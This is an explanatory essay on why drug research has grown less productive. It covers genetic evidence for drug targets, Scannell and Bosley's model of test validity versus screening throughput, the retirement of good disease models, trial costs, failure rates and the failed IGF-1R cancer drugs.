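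Minikel and colleagues, who included two of Nelson's original team, repeated the analysis with 29,476 pairs, of which 2,166 had genetic support. They measured

relative success = (share of supported pairs that succeed) / (share of unsupported pairs that succeed)

and got 2.6 for the whole path from Phase 1 to the market. The advantage was largest in Phases 2 and 3, the tests of whether a drug works, which fits the idea that genetic evidence mostly helps to predict whether acting on the target will change the disease.

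Newer estimates are similar. Tsepilov and colleagues, at the research consortium Open Targets, put the ratio at 2.76 for GWAS evidence. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the Minikel result at 2.6 to 2.7 and got 2.9 with a carefully curated public source of trial data. But when they pooled several public sources, the ratio fell to about 1.5. Part of the fall came from a higher baseline success rate, which was 36 percent in the pooled data instead of 14 percent. If 36 percent of unsupported pairs succeed, the ratio can't exceed 2.8 even if every supported pair succeeds. Pooling also made the matching of drugs to diseases less precise. The curated figure is probably the better guide, but the estimate clearly depends heavily on the choice of trial data.

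Most projects with genetic support still fail. If 10 percent of unsupported projects succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that 26 percent of supported ones do. The effect on the industry as a whole is also small while supported projects are rare. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8 percent of the pairs then in human trials, which raises the average success rate by less than 8 percent (1 + 1.6 × 0.048 ≈ 1.08). King and colleagues put the share at 15 percent and cite a forecast that raising it to 50 percent would cut direct research costs per drug by about 22 percent, give or take 13 percentage points.

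### Where genetic evidence helps less

The benefit varies by disease. In the Minikel data, the ratio was above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, and above 2 in 11 of the 17 disease areas. Minikel and colleagues suspect that the ratio is lower where drugs mostly relieve symptoms. A painkiller can work well without acting on the cause of the pain, so genetic studies of the underlying disease may never identify the drug's target.

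It also depends on knowing which gene a variant affects. Mendelian evidence usually identifies the gene, and its ratio in the Minikel study was 3.7. Most GWAS variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so researchers have to infer which gene they affect. Tsepilov and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to do this, and it beat the simple rule of choosing the nearest gene on known gene–disease pairs. However, *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared Open Targets' predictions with drug approvals across 445 diseases and found that they did no better than the nearest-gene rule. The new model picks the nearest gene 81 percent of the time, so it can improve on that rule in at most 19 percent of cases.

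Some of the apparent benefit of genetic support may reflect how easy the diseases are. If geneticists and drug developers both do well on diseases with simple biology, genetic support will be correlated with success even if it didn't help anyone choose targets. When Tsepilov and colleagues adjusted for differences between disease areas and for the size of the genetic studies, the odds ratio for approval fell from 3.62 to 3.14. King and colleagues also found a benefit after controlling for types of target and disease. Easier disease areas therefore explain some of the advantage but probably not most of it, although these adjustments are too broad to rule out differences between diseases in the same area.

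These studies also don't show what happens when a company uses genetic evidence to choose its targets. Most of the genetic support in the Minikel data was discovered after the drug projects had begun. When the genetic discovery came first, it took an average of 13 years to reach a first human trial and 21 years to reach approval, so there are few such drugs to study.

Tsepilov and colleagues analysed 100,526 GWAS and linked 78 percent of all protein-coding genes to at least one human trait, so having such a link now does little to distinguish one gene from another. They got a much higher success ratio, 4.8, by keeping only genes that had a variant that alters the protein and links to two to five areas of medicine. That ratio will probably be lower for future drugs, because they chose the criteria after seeing which targets had succeeded. Analyses of this kind have also become easy to run,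 and *Common pitfalls in drug target Mendelian randomization* warns that false positives are widespread.

Type 2 diabetes shows how much the kind of evidence matters. For each kind of study, Minikel and colleagues counted the genes linked to the disease and how many of them were targets of drugs already on the market.

| Evidence linking the gene to diabetes | Genes | Targets of marketed drugs | Share |
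|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| GWAS before 2020 only | 217 | 1 | 0.5% |
| New in GWAS since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.3% |

The 21 percent can't be used to forecast success for new Mendelian genes, because some diabetes drugs are older than the genetic evidence for their targets. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* notes that GWAS confirmed the targets of sulfonylureas and glitazones only after both drug classes were established. GWAS evidence still has some value, even though its shares are small. Among drugs that had already reached human trials, Minikel and colleagues found that support from recent GWAS predicted success about as well as support from older ones. But a company choosing a new target has to start from the whole list of genes linked to the disease. Cheap sequencing helped most when it showed what happens to people who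 have too much or too little of a protein. With several hundred more genes weakly linked to diabetes, the company has much the same problem choosing a target as it had in 2001.

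## Why can a slightly worse test cancel a hundredfold increase in testing?

A slightly worse test can cancel a hundredfold increase in testing because the best score in a batch rises very slowly as the batch grows, while a worse test makes every high score less informative. Scannell and Bosley (2016) showed this in *When Quality Beats Quantity* with a statistical model of drug discovery. They judged a test by its predictive validity, which is how closely its ranking of candidates matches a ranking by the outcome that matters. They expect their results to hold for many other searches in which successes are rare, so the model may also apply to AI agents that test many research ideas.

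### The model

Each candidate in the model has a test score, *Y*, and a true outcome, *R*. For a compound, *Y* might be how tightly it binds a protein and *R* how well it would work in patients. The two follow a bivariate normal distribution, so each has a bell curve, here with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single number, the correlation ρ (rho), describes how closely they are related. This correlation is the test's predictive validity. A test with a ρ of 1 ranks the candidates perfectly, while one with a ρ of 0 is no better than picking at random.

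The company advances every candidate whose score reaches a decision threshold. A candidate counts as good if its true outcome reaches a separate threshold, such as the standard for FDA approval. Suppose a company tests 10,000 candidates, of which the best 10 percent are good, and advances the 10 percent with the highest scores. The model then gives roughly these numbers:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
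| Good candidates advanced (true positives) | 320 | 690 |
| Bad candidates advanced (false positives) | 680 | 310 |
| Good candidates rejected (false negatives) | 680 | 310 |
| Bad candidates rejected (true negatives) | 8,320 | 8,690 |

Three ratios summarise a table like this:

true positive rate = good candidates advanced / all good candidates

false positive rate = bad candidates advanced / all bad candidates

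positive predictive value = good candidates advanced / all candidates advanced

With the weaker test, the positive predictive value is 32 percent, so about two-thirds of the candidates that go forward are bad. The value rises to 69 percent with the better test. Positive predictive value matters a great deal in drug research because each later stage costs more per candidate.

The company can also raise the positive predictive value by setting a stricter threshold, but then fewer candidates pass. At a threshold of 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, one candidate in 100 passes. At 3.09, one in 1,000 passes, so the company has to test ten times as many candidates to send the same number forward. In this model, higher throughput helps by letting the company set a stricter threshold.

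When candidates go through several stages, the effects multiply:

good-to-bad ratio after a stage = good-to-bad ratio before it × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

In the example, the company starts with one good candidate for every nine bad ones. The weaker test multiplies that ratio by a little over four, and the better one by about 20.

The share of candidates that pass doesn't measure how good the test is, since 10 percent pass in both columns. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, modelled a trial that 39 percent of drugs passed at every level of validity. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the chance that a passing drug was worth developing by a relative 18 percent. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increased that chance by only 1.5 percent, probably because such a lenient threshold already lets nearly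 all the good drugs through. Improving a good test helps more when the threshold is stricter. If only the top 10 percent advance, as in the table, going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the positive predictive value from 56 to 69 percent.

### Picking the best of many candidates

A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not from Scannell and Bosley's paper, shows why volume adds so little. A company tests *N* candidates and keeps only the one with the highest score. In the model, a candidate's true outcome is partly predictable from its score and partly noise:

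*R* = ρ*Y* + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

The noise averages out to zero, so

expected outcome of the winner = ρ × expected highest score among *N* candidates

The paper *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the expected highest score, (0.2069 ln(ln *N*) + 0.942)⁴. It comes to about 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 4.39 for 100,000. Multiplying by ρ gives the winner's expected outcome, in standard deviations above the average candidate:

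| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.20 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 2.92 | 3.95 |

If the company tests 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 but ρ falls from 0.50 to 0.37, the winner's expected outcome is 0.37 × 4.39 = 1.62, the same as before.

Testing more candidates helps most when the test is good. The hundredfold increase adds about 1.0 standard deviations when ρ is 0.9, but only 0.1 when ρ is 0.1. When ρ is 0.1, the top-scoring candidate out of 100,000 is on average slightly worse than the top-scoring candidate out of four when ρ is 0.5.

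The highest score rises slowly because extreme values are rare in a bell curve. For large *N* it grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*), so another hundredfold increase, from 100,000 to 10 million candidates, adds only 0.9 standard deviations.

### What Scannell and Bosley found

Scannell and Bosley calculated the positive predictive value for throughputs of up to 10 million and values of ρ from 0 to 0.98, assuming either one good candidate in 100 or one in 100,000. Over much of this range, a change of 0.1 in ρ had a larger effect than a tenfold change in throughput. When ρ was very low, raising throughput by several orders of magnitude barely helped.

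*Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 review by Scannell, Bosley and six other researchers, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and a company advances the top one in 10,000. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the positive predictive value, from 5 to 10 percent. Without raising ρ, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement.

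A company could also use several mediocre tests one after another. Scannell and Bosley modelled this with a starting pool in which 10 percent of candidates were good. They set each test's threshold at the top 10 percent of that pool and assumed the tests were as closely correlated with each other as with the outcome. To find one good candidate, the company had to test 14 with a single test that had a 0.9 correlation with the outcome, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. With a perfect test, it would have had to test ten. The single 0.9 test also had a higher positive predictive value than either combination.

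Adding more tests was very wasteful when the tests were really poor. Four tests at 0.3 required about 739 candidates for each good one found, and about half of those that passed all four were still bad.

### When another test makes decisions worse

An additional test can even lower the share of good candidates among those that pass. Suppose a company tests how tightly compounds bind an isolated protein, and the results have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome in patients. It then adds a second binding test, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first but only 0.2 with the outcome. Large, greasy compounds might do well on both tests and badly in patients.

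The added test mostly repeats the original test. Among compounds with the same score on the original, those that score higher on the added test are worse on average. This happens whenever the added test's correlation with the outcome (here 0.2) is lower than the product of the other two correlations (here 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4).

The table applies this to 10,000 candidates. As before, 10 percent of them are good and the thresholds are set at the top 10 percent. The last row replaces the added binding test with one that also has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome but is unrelated to the original test. The figures are approximate calculations from the same kind of model, not results from the paper.

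| Tests | Candidates that pass | Share that are good | Candidates tested per good one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test only | 1,000 | 32% | 31 |
| Original plus overlapping test | 560 | 27% | 67 |
| Original plus unrelated test | 100 | 47% | 210 |

Scannell and Bosley held the first test at 0.5, varied the other, and found two effects. A company makes better decisions with two unrelated tests, but few candidates do well on both. It therefore needs a larger pool, so throughput is clearly useful in this case.

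Agreement between two laboratory tests is weak evidence that either one predicts what happens in patients. A screen may predict the next laboratory test very well, making the company's early choices look successful, but still not predict the results of human trials.

The 2022 review applies this to a dispute in cancer research over whether different collections of cancer cell lines give consistent results. Critics treat disagreement between collections as a flaw, but the review points out that it would make combining their results more useful, as long as each collection contains some information about patients.

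Scannell told Lubroth that he co-founded the company Etheros because the evidence for its compounds had what he jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". The compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in macaques, rats, mice and pigs, with conditions ranging from crushed spinal cords to normal ageing. Each of these models may fail to predict human results, but for different reasons, so it would be surprising if they were all wrong in the same direction. Scannell has a financial interest in this argument, and only human trials can show whether it is correct.

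### Do good disease models retire themselves?

A disease model is an animal, cell culture or other system that stands in for patients. Scannell and Bosley suggest that the best models fall out of use because they help researchers find good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics. Companies then have little reason to keep working on those diseases, so they move to ones that are still hard to treat, often because the models for them are poor. Researchers may keep using a poor model for decades if there is no cure and no better model. The average validity of the models in use can therefore fall even if no individual model gets worse.

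In one of their examples, animal experiments predicted the effects of drugs that block stomach acid well, and the resulting drugs were so safe and effective that little commercial demand remained for new ones. Cancer is the opposite case. The US National Cancer Institute began routine screening on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells in 1955 and switched to 60 human cell lines in 1985. Between 2000 and 2015, cancer drugs still had the highest failure rate in human trials of any major disease area.

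Another good model is the rat without ovaries, which loses bone much as women do after menopause. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* attributes the 83.7 percent success rate of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials to this model.

The hypothesis resembles the common claim that drug companies have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Scannell and Bosley dislike that claim because it is often circular, since people judge how high the fruit hangs by how hard it was to pick. Their hypothesis avoids this, at least in principle, because researchers could assess how good a disease model is without looking at how productive the research was.

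They also suggest that the industry puts too much faith in simple molecular tests because managers can easily measure throughput and cost per test and report them to their superiors, but can only make an educated guess about a new test's validity.

Nobody has measured the average validity of disease models over time, so its decline remains a hypothesis. The best related evidence is a comparison across diseases by Shih and colleagues, cited in the 2022 review, which covers about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease. Some pairings, such as proton pump inhibitors for duodenal ulcers, succeeded every time, while others failed every time. This fits the idea that some diseases have much better models than others, but it can't show that companies moved from the good models to the poor ones.

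The record of human trials is also ambiguous. Scannell and Bosley write that drugs were more likely to fail in trials in the 2010s than in the 1970s, which is hard to reconcile with the flat success rates in Lubroth's summary. Falling validity could have kept success rates flat by cancelling the gains from throughput. But in that case, something else must have made each attempt so much more expensive.

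### Evidence from real tests

Scannell and colleagues' 2022 review illustrates the model with the history of antibiotics. In the early 1930s the German bacteriologist Gerhard Domagk tested perhaps several hundred dyes on infected mice. One of them protected the mice, and further work on it led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. A screen on isolated proteins or bacterial cultures would have missed that dye, because it had no effect on bacteria until the animal's body converted it into its active form.

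They compare Domagk's work with the target-based screens of the 1990s and early 2000s, which drew on libraries of about 10 million compounds. In their model, if one compound in 1,000 is good enough, the best of 200 compounds chosen with a test at 0.8 has about a 9 percent chance of working, while the best of 10 million chosen with a test at 0.2 has about a 2 percent chance.

However, the values 0.8 and 0.2 are assumed, not measured. Domagk also had an easier task, because his drug only had to work against streptococci, while the later companies wanted drugs that killed many kinds of bacteria. The review's answer is that companies found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and 1960s with tests similar to Domagk's. This is reasonable, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of test quality from the effect of how many easy antibiotics were left to find.

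Hepatitis C is a better example because the new test came before the drugs. Scientists identified the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. In 1999 Lohmann and colleagues reported a "replicon", a shortened version of the virus's genetic material that copies itself inside cells. Researchers later added a gene for a light-producing protein to some replicons so they could measure the copying. They used replicons to screen many compounds and improve the ones that reduced copying, and the resulting drugs now cure most patients.

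A replicon can't form a complete virus, so it is less realistic than an infected cell. But it includes the machinery that the drugs need to block, and it gives consistent results. A test can be valid without being complicated, and once researchers had a valid one, high throughput was very useful.

Stroke research shows what happens when animal tests poorly predict results in people. According to a 2007 count that the review quotes, at least 883 candidate treatments had been tried in animals with some sign of benefit, and 97 of these had gone into human trials. Only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. In animal studies of another drug, tirilazad, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke, but in the failed human trials the typical delay was five hours. The animal experiments may have been accurate for very early treatment, but they couldn't predict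 how the drug would work in patients treated hours later.

The review calls the conditions under which a test is predictive its "domain of validity". The older cancer screens used fast-growing cells and found drugs that worked well in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia, but had limited use in most other cancers. So a test's ρ depends on which patients, treatments and outcomes the company wants to predict.

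### Where the model is weakest

Scannell and Bosley chose to compare a 0.1 increase in correlation with a tenfold increase in throughput because they think most drug researchers would regard the first as trivial and the second as large. The comparison leaves out cost, which a company choosing between them needs to know. Robots can make a test ten times faster at a fairly predictable cost, but nobody can say in advance what it would cost to raise ρ from 0.4 to 0.5, or whether it is possible.

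The model also assumes a fixed pool of candidates, whereas chemists keep adding new compounds as they improve their hits. Scannell and Bosley suggest treating this work as one combined test, which is fine for a rough estimate but hides how chemists learn. Faster testing could help them learn sooner, as long as the results lead them toward better compounds. A company can also improve the pool with a better library or better targets, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

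The exact numbers depend on the assumption of a bell curve. If outstanding candidates are more common than a bell curve implies, testing more candidates helps more. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often, but not always, similar. The model can also overstate the benefit of high throughput, because it assumes that the correlation holds even for extreme scores. In practice, the highest scores may come from compounds that score well because of a fault in the test.

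Scannell also has a commercial interest in the subject. The 2022 review discloses that his consultancy's clients have included companies that sell disease models. This is a reason to be more careful about the historical examples, which he and his co-authors chose, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

### Can companies measure and improve validity?

Companies can rarely measure predictive validity directly. They would need to give patients a representative sample of drug candidates, including ones that did badly in the laboratory, which would be unethical and expensive. Instead, they give people only the candidates that pass the laboratory tests, so nobody finds out which rejected ones would have worked. Even with suitable data, researchers would need hundreds of candidates to distinguish confidently between correlations of 0.5 and 0.7. Companies also have less reason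 to want a good estimate once a disease has enough successful drugs to provide one.

The 2022 review therefore recommends structured estimates. Researchers would ask how closely a model matches the biology of the disease, whether its doses and measurements resemble those in human trials, whether the experiments are blinded and repeatable, and which patients the results should apply to. They would then estimate the correlation and give a range, such as 0.7 with a lower limit of 0.4, instead of scoring the model four out of five.

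One such system, the Framework to Identify Models of Disease, scores animal models in eight areas. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to adapt it and another week or two to score each rodent model. That work would cost very little compared with the roughly $100 million that a large company spends, including on failures, for each drug candidate it gets into human trials. But the scores are still judgements, and the review estimates that researchers would need about 70 models of known quality to turn just three such scores into a reliable formula.

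When enough drugs have already been given to people, researchers can check a test against the drugs' known effects. *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* describes this kind of check on a small device in which human liver cells grow in two channels. Industry guidelines require such devices to distinguish seven drugs that harm the liver from seven chemically similar drugs that are harmless or less harmful.

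The chip correctly flagged 12 of 15 drugs known to be toxic to the liver, according to the commentary *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*. That is a true positive rate of 80 percent, but with only 15 drugs, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 52 to 96 percent. A test for toxicity is also easier to validate than a test for benefit, because doctors have already recorded which drugs damage the liver, while many diseases have no effective drugs to use for comparison.

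Scannell and Bosley also suspect that experienced scientists often have a fair idea of which models are poor but give too much weight to cost, speed and fashion. They advise scientists to trust that judgement more, even if it means screening a tenth as many candidates. In the 2022 review's financial model, raising the combined validity of all the work before human trials from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth nearly as much as doubling the profit on every drug the company launches. But if a company pays for a better test, much of the benefit may go to its rivals.

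## How much of the decline was caused by poor choices?

Poor choices probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has measured how much. The closest estimate comes from comparing two cost studies, covering roughly the 1990s and the 2000s. About 40 percent of the rise in cost per approved drug between the two studies came from extra failures, and the other 60 percent came from higher spending on each drug tested. The share caused by poor choices could be higher or lower than 40 percent, because some drugs fail even when a company has chosen as well as anyone could, and some of the extra spending also came from poor choices.

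### The decline began before the new tools

The decline described by Eroom's law starts in 1950, about forty years before drug companies adopted high-throughput screening. At one halving every nine years, the number of drugs per dollar fell about 22-fold by 1990 and a further 4.7-fold by 2010. Scannell and colleagues noted in 2012 that the rate of decline was similar in each ten-year period, so there was no sudden drop when companies began using high-throughput screening.

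The new tools therefore can't have started the decline, and they may not have contributed to it. The fall might even have been steeper without them. To find out, researchers would have to compare companies that used the tools with similar companies that didn't, but the tools spread too widely for that. The history supports the weaker claim that making compounds, testing them and sequencing DNA far more quickly was not enough to reverse the trend.

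The steady slope is also hard to reconcile with other explanations. Congress tightened drug regulation in 1962, twelve years after the decline began, and health systems started to favour cheap generic drugs only in the 1980s. Scannell argues that a good explanation has to account for both the size of the decline and its gradual progress. No single event can explain both. Several overlapping causes could, although it would be something of a coincidence if their combined effect stayed so constant for sixty years.

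### Competition from old drugs

Of the four causes that Scannell and his co-authors proposed in 2012, he now considers the "better than the Beatles" problem arguably the most important. New drugs have to improve on old ones, much as a songwriter would have to outdo the Beatles if all their records were free and nobody tired of them. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth of a new branded drug's, and it works as well as before. Generics grew from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90 percent today. Companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s.

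An effective older drug also makes later trials larger. Suppose that 40 percent of patients recover on a placebo and 80 percent recover on the first effective drug. A trial with about 20 patients in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If 85 percent recover on a later drug, a trial comparing it with the first needs about 900 patients in each group. The FDA doesn't generally require a new drug to beat the existing ones, but doctors and insurers have little reason to pay for one that doesn't.

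Companies have responded by moving to diseases that still lack good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread. Scannell and Bosley pointed out that these diseases often have poor laboratory models. A company could therefore become better at choosing drugs and still see more of them fail.

This explanation fits a gradual decline, since the stock of good drugs only grows. It fits the 1950s and 1960s less well, because new drugs then had far fewer old ones to compete with.

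### Stricter rules and bigger budgets

The evidence for the "cautious regulator" is mostly historical. After the 1962 law, further scandals led to more requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried drugs on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and Scannell suspects that this was extremely productive. If so, part of the decline came from treating patients decently, and no company could have avoided it by choosing better drugs.

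Overspending is harder to test, because productivity is measured as approvals per dollar of research spending. If approvals hold steady, extra spending lowers that figure whether a company wasted the money or needed it for a larger trial. The argument that companies wasted money is that, until about 2000, drug companies earned such high returns that they could solve problems by adding people and money. Scannell thinks this habit has probably weakened since returns fell.

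Cancer research may be an exception. High prices for cancer drugs in the United States have attracted so much investment that many companies now pursue a limited set of targets. Scannell suspects that this crowding has raised the failure rate, though he told Lubroth that he hadn't seen a proper analysis.

### Are good ideas running out?

Drug research may also have become less productive because earlier researchers made the easiest discoveries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found a similar pattern well beyond medicine. They measured research productivity as a field's rate of progress divided by the number of researchers it took, and found that it halves about every 13 years across the US economy. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early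 1970s.

A halving every 13 years adds up to a fall of about 25-fold over six decades. If drug research had followed the same course as the rest of the economy, that would explain much of the hundredfold decline without any mistakes peculiar to drug companies. The comparison is rough because Bloom and his colleagues adjust research spending for researchers' wages, while Eroom's law adjusts it for general inflation. Wages rose faster than prices, so the decline in drug research looks steeper than it would if spending were adjusted for wages.

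Scannell's complaint that low-hanging fruit explanations are circular also applies to Bloom's measure, which can't show whether ideas got harder to find or the ways of looking for them got worse. In his OECD essay, Scannell argues that the returns on new ideas can shrink even if the ideas are no harder to find. A new way to lower blood pressure might be easy to think of, but it has to compete with several cheap pills that already work.

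### Did companies get better at choosing?

The strongest evidence that companies chose poorly is that the success rate of small-molecule drugs in human trials stayed roughly flat for about 50 years, as Scannell and his co-authors pointed out in 2012. Over that time, companies gained molecular targets, larger compound libraries and many more laboratory tests for rejecting bad candidates. If these had helped them choose better, a larger share of the drugs entering trials should have worked in people.

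*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) compiles 60 estimates of the failure rate from 25 publications. The estimates cover Phase 1 to approval, though some leave out failures at the approval stage. The last column of the table is calculated from the mean.

| Decade | Mean failure rate | Range of estimates | Drugs entering trials per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 89.7% | 77–98.2% | 9.7 |
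| 1970s | 80.8% | 70–89.3% | 5.2 |
| 1980s | 79.5% | 68.8–84.8% | 4.9 |
| 1990s | 88.1% | 81–97.6% | 8.4 |
| 2000s | 90.7% | 86.2–95% | 10.8 |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 90.8% | 78.3–94% | 10.9 |

The success rate was about the same at the start and end of the period, but it roughly doubled after the 1960s before falling back. This explains how Scannell could describe success rates as flat in one paper and as falling since the 1970s in another. The timing of the fall also reflects badly on mass screening and genomics, which companies adopted in the 1990s.

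The early figures are shaky because many of the older studies covered fewer than 100 drugs, and the averages give a small survey the same weight as a database of thousands. Estimates differ even for recent drugs. Applied Clinical Trials' *Drug Success Rates Remain Low* (2010) put the success rate at one in six for drugs that companies had discovered themselves, while a Tufts University study four years later put it at about one in eight. Several of the researchers behind the 60 estimates also work for groups that oppose animal testing or for companies that sell alternatives to it. They registered their methods in advance, which limits how much these affiliations could have affected the numbers.

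Filipova and colleagues also looked at why drugs failed. On average, about 77 percent of failures had biological causes, mainly that the drug didn't work or wasn't safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes. The proportions changed little from decade to decade, so business decisions to drop drugs can't explain much of the pattern.

A biological failure means the earlier tests were misleading, but the company may have had no better test. If the best available mouse model is a poor guide to Alzheimer's disease, a company that relies on it has had bad luck or has picked a hard disease. It has chosen poorly only if it could have known better. Scannell thinks companies often could have. He told Lubroth that drug-company scientists generally knew more about the faults of their disease models than he did, but rarely admitted that a model was bad because they feared managers would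 cut their programme.

The record shows that the new tools didn't make human trials more successful overall. It doesn't show that companies became worse at choosing, because they were also taking on harder diseases. Better selection could have offset the added difficulty and left the success rate unchanged.

### Costlier trials or more failures?

The cost of an approved drug depends on how much a company spends on each candidate and on how many candidates fail. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2014), in *Cost of Developing a New Drug*, separated the two. They collected costs for 106 drugs from 10 companies, all first tested in people between 1995 and 2007, and compared the results with those of their previous study. The cost per approved drug had risen about 2.45-fold, from $1,044 million to $2,558 million in 2013 dollars. These figures include the cost of failures and the return investors could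 have earned elsewhere while they waited.

They then calculated how much the cost would have changed if only one factor had:

| Factor | Change in cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| Spending on each drug | +85.5% |
| Risk of failure | +47.3% |
| Development time | −5.6% |
| Cost of capital | −3.1% |

The effects multiply, so together they should multiply the cost by about 1.855 × 1.473 × 0.944 × 0.969 = 2.50, which is close to the actual figure. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 60 percent of the upward pressure and failures for about 40 percent. Human trials made up about 56 percent of the total rise in cost, and the work before them made up the rest. FDA reviews got shorter, which lowered the cost slightly.

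The split covers only the last part of the long decline, when the failure rate was rising. Over a longer period, failures explain much less of the decline. Drugs per dollar halved every nine years between 1963 and 2010, a 37-fold fall. The success rate in the earlier table fell by only about a tenth, from 10.3 to 9.2 percent. Nearly all of the decline must therefore have come from higher spending per drug that entered trials, including spending on laboratory work before the trials.

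Laboratory work also became more expensive, although its tools became cheaper. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that all the work before human trials cost $109 million per approved drug in the 1970s and $1,098 million in the latest study, a tenfold rise after inflation. They had to derive these figures from companies' overall budgets, and the figures include work on every drug that later failed. They still suggest that cheaper screening did not lower the cost of discovery.

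Poor choice of candidates could explain a large part of the decline, but not all of it. If about one in ten candidates succeeds, perfect choices would have given companies at most ten times as many drugs for their money. That would offset 3.3 halvings in the number of drugs per dollar, about half of the 6.7 that occurred between 1950 and 2010. The real gain would be smaller, because every candidate would have to go through an expensive Phase 3 trial.

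Some researchers now argue that slow and costly trials are the main constraint. According to *How Inefficient are Clinical Trials?*, a common estimate is about $40,000 per patient, and George Yancopoulos of the drug company Regeneron has seen costs rise from $10,000 to as much as $500,000. Regeneron mostly works on rare and serious diseases, so the upper figure is probably not typical. The health policy institute Duke-Margolis (2026) attributes part of the burden to separate data systems and measurements that don't fit into patients' routine care.

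A valid test doesn't guarantee a productive field. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, gives the example of osteoporosis in Asimov Press. Companies have an unusually good animal model for this disease, and most of its Phase 3 trials succeed, yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. A company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are uncommon even in people at high risk, so trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Good cheap drugs for osteoporosis already exist, which probably also discourages investment.

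Teslo also cites 2015 research comparing blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepted early signs of benefit in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half for solid tumours. Companies could run shorter trials for blood cancers and invested 112 percent more in them.

Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* argues that trials can teach researchers how to make better drugs, in response to critics who say cheaper trials would just let companies gamble on more bad ones. Its example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors engineer a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer and return them to the body. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. In small trials, usually with fewer than ten people, researchers tracked the engineered cells in the blood and found that they recognised the cancer but soon faded away. They then added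 a second activation signal, and in a trial published in 2011 the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months. In the trial behind the first approved CAR-T therapy, 82 percent of patients went into complete remission.

CAR-T shows why the cost of trials and the quality of choices are hard to separate. When each human trial is expensive, companies run fewer of them and rely more on mice and cells, so they have less human evidence for choosing the next drug. However, CAR-T is one success chosen in hindsight, and many small trials produce very little useful evidence.

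### Sixteen cancer drugs for one target

The clearest poor choice in cancer research may be the decision to target the insulin-like growth factor 1 receptor (IGF-1R). This protein sits on the surface of cells and helps them grow and survive when a hormone binds to it. Many tumours have it, so companies hoped that blocking it would slow or kill the tumours. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* (Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues, 2023) found 16 drugs aimed at IGF-1R that entered cancer trials since 2003. Companies and public institutions tested them in 183 trials with an estimated 12,396 patients. Regulators approved none of the drugs for cancer.

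A commercial database had cost estimates for 129 of the trials, totalling about $1.63 billion. Jentzsch and colleagues, who include Scannell, then looked for published tests of the drugs in mice carrying human tumours. In half of the 62 results, the drug reduced tumour growth by less than 50 percent. In several tests it had no effect, and in two the tumours grew faster. Many researchers also started treatment before the tumours were fully established, and most didn't check whether the tumours grew back afterwards.

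Jentzsch and colleagues argue that these results should have warned companies that IGF-1R was not a well-validated target. But only four of the 35 publications they surveyed had appeared by the end of 2008, the year the first Phase 3 trials began, which weakens this argument. Companies often publish experiments years after running them, so they may have known more at the time than had been published. The unpublished results may also have been worse, since companies tend to publish their best data.

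Sixteen failures are also less surprising than they sound, because more than 95 percent of cancer drugs fail in human trials. If each of the 16 had an independent 5 percent chance of success, all of them would fail about 44 percent of the time (0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44). But all 16 drugs blocked IGF-1R, so their chances of success weren't independent. If blocking it does little for cancer patients, trying a sixteenth drug adds almost nothing to the chance that one will work.

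Companies and institutions nevertheless started more trials almost every year until 2012. Jentzsch and colleagues suspect herd behaviour, encouraged by the success of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that blocks another growth receptor. Each company may have had a sensible reason to join in, since it could lose a large market if a rival's drug worked. For the industry as a whole, the trials were a poor use of $1.63 billion and the time of thousands of very ill patients.

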